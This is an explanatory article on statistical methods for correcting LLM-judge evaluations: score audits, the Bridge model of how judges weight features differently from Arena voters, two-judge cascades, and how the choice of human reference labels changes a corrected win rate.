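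The unhelpful policy failed its audit. On a scale from 0 to 1, its converted scores were 0.31 too high on average, because GPT-4.1 nano rated this kind of reply much more leniently than GPT-5 did. The policy still came last, scoring about 0.48 after adjustment, compared with roughly 0.75 for the others. Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the estimated score of any policy that fails, or recalibrating with labels for that policy. The audit checks only the average, so a judge that overrated long replies and underrated short ones by the same amount could pass.

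They estimate the cost at $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything. This excludes the audits, for which they recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. Auditing the other four policies would add roughly $0.44 to $1.76, so the method would be at least nine times cheaper than full labelling, instead of nearly fourteen.

A separate test on 9,999 pairs of Arena replies compared this method with the error-rate correction. With the same number of trusted labels, this method's confidence intervals were about nine times narrower, partly because it used the judge's full range of scores instead of reducing each to a win or a loss. But when reply A won 30% of the labelled pairs and about 51% of the test pairs, this method's estimates were 14 points too low, while the error-rate correction was off by less than one point.

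### Modelling the gap between judges and voters

The corrections so far adjust averages. Bridge, a statistical model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, adjusts the probabilities for each battle. It assumes that the judge's preference is a rescaled version of people's preference, plus extra weight on particular features:

judge's score = *β* × human score + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

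Each *x* is the difference between the replies in one feature, such as length. Its *γ* is positive if the judge values the feature more than people do and negative if the judge values it less. Nobody can observe the human score directly, so the method converts the judge's stated probabilities into scores, then finds the values of *β* and *γ* that best predict the human votes.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 5,000 Arena battles from a release of 100,000. Even without any features, fitting their model to 20 to 320 votes made the judges' probabilities more accurate and better calibrated. A plain logistic regression on those probabilities also helped, and their model clearly beat it only on the other dataset, which contains replies that people had rated against detailed guidelines.

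The fitted weights show where judges differed from Arena voters:

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | Range across six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 rates two replies equally, but one is one standard deviation longer. With *β* set to 1 and no other differences, the statistical model adds 0.54 to the longer reply's log-odds, which raises its predicted chance of winning from 50% to 63%.

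Arena voters favoured long replies more than these AI judges did, which is surprising because evaluators often assume that AI judges favour long replies too much. The judges may well have favoured them too, but penalising long replies in the judges' scores would have moved those scores further from the voters' preferences.

None of the gaps was statistically significant on technical prompts, but that group was smaller, so real differences could have gone undetected. Like the style-control coefficients, the weights also can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for useful detail, so the model would make the judge favour longer replies in either case.

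### Passing uncertain verdicts to a costlier judge

An evaluator can also pay for a better verdict only when the cheap judge's confidence is low. In this setup, called a cascade, the cheap judge outputs a probability for each verdict. The system accepts the verdict if the probability is above a threshold and otherwise sends the comparison to a more expensive judge.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. JEV is a commercial judge that returns probabilities without a written explanation. It costs about four cents per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 Astra costs about $12. The researchers fixed the threshold for sending pairs to GPT-6 Astra before testing the cascade on 1,610 pairs of replies from RewardBench and JudgeBench. The cascade sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone,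 at 41% of the cost.

JEV nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on chat quality and safety, where a judge can often see the answer in the text. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. JEV's confidence tended to be lower on the pairs it got wrong, so the cascade sent many of the difficult ones to GPT-6 Astra, which could solve them. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the cascade sent 65% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and closed 94% of a 12-point gap.

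In arena battles, a judge may also be uncertain because voters disagree. Suppose a cheap judge gives one reply a 55% chance of winning in each of 100 battles. If the battles involve difficult sums, the judge may be right in 55 of them and a better judge in 95. But if they involve birthday poems on which voters split 55 to 45, even a more expensive judge can be right at most 55% of the time on average.

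The cheap judge's probability is the same in both cases, so a threshold can't separate them. The evaluator could check on a sample of uncertain battles whether the more expensive judge matches more votes than the cheap one, and stop sending it the kinds of battles where it doesn't.

Confidence can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues tested judges on long prose without a reference text, every AI judge did little better than chance but still had high confidence. A cascade would accept many of those verdicts without getting a verdict from another judge.

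Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used human labels for 5,003 judgments, including essay grades and ratings of chatbot replies. They tested cascades, in which a first judge passes the cases it is less sure of to a second. The first judge was JEV or a similar open model, and the second was an ordinary language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the thresholds for passing cases on, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

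The main reason is that the judges made the same mistakes. On JEV's most confident errors, the second judges repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On every dataset with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that cascades mainly save money, which is consistent with the results from JudgeBench. An evaluator who wants to predict human preferences also needs human labels for some battles where the cheap judge is confident, because a cascade never sends those to the second judge.

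### A correction depends on its reference

Suppose the evaluator in the first example has two groups label the same 200 battles. Ordinary users favour the model in 125 of them. Fact-checkers, who choose the more accurate reply, favour it in 90. The judge favours it in 120, or 60%, which is also its rate across all battles.

| Source of the trusted labels | Gap from the judge | Corrected win rate |
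|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | +2.5 points | 62.5% |
| Fact-checkers | −15 points | 45% |

Both corrections can be statistically sound. One estimates how often users prefer the model, and the other estimates how often it is more accurate than its opponent, so more labels would make each estimate more precise but would not make the two agree.

The methods don't determine which kind of trusted label to use. Maia Polo and colleagues say their method works with any reference the evaluator picks, including one person's judgment or a consensus. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the trusted labels reflect what the people concerned value, and treat the choice of labels as a question of governance outside their work. A company deciding which chatbot its customers will enjoy has a reason to use the first row, while a pharmacy deciding which one can safely answer questions about medicines needs the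 second.
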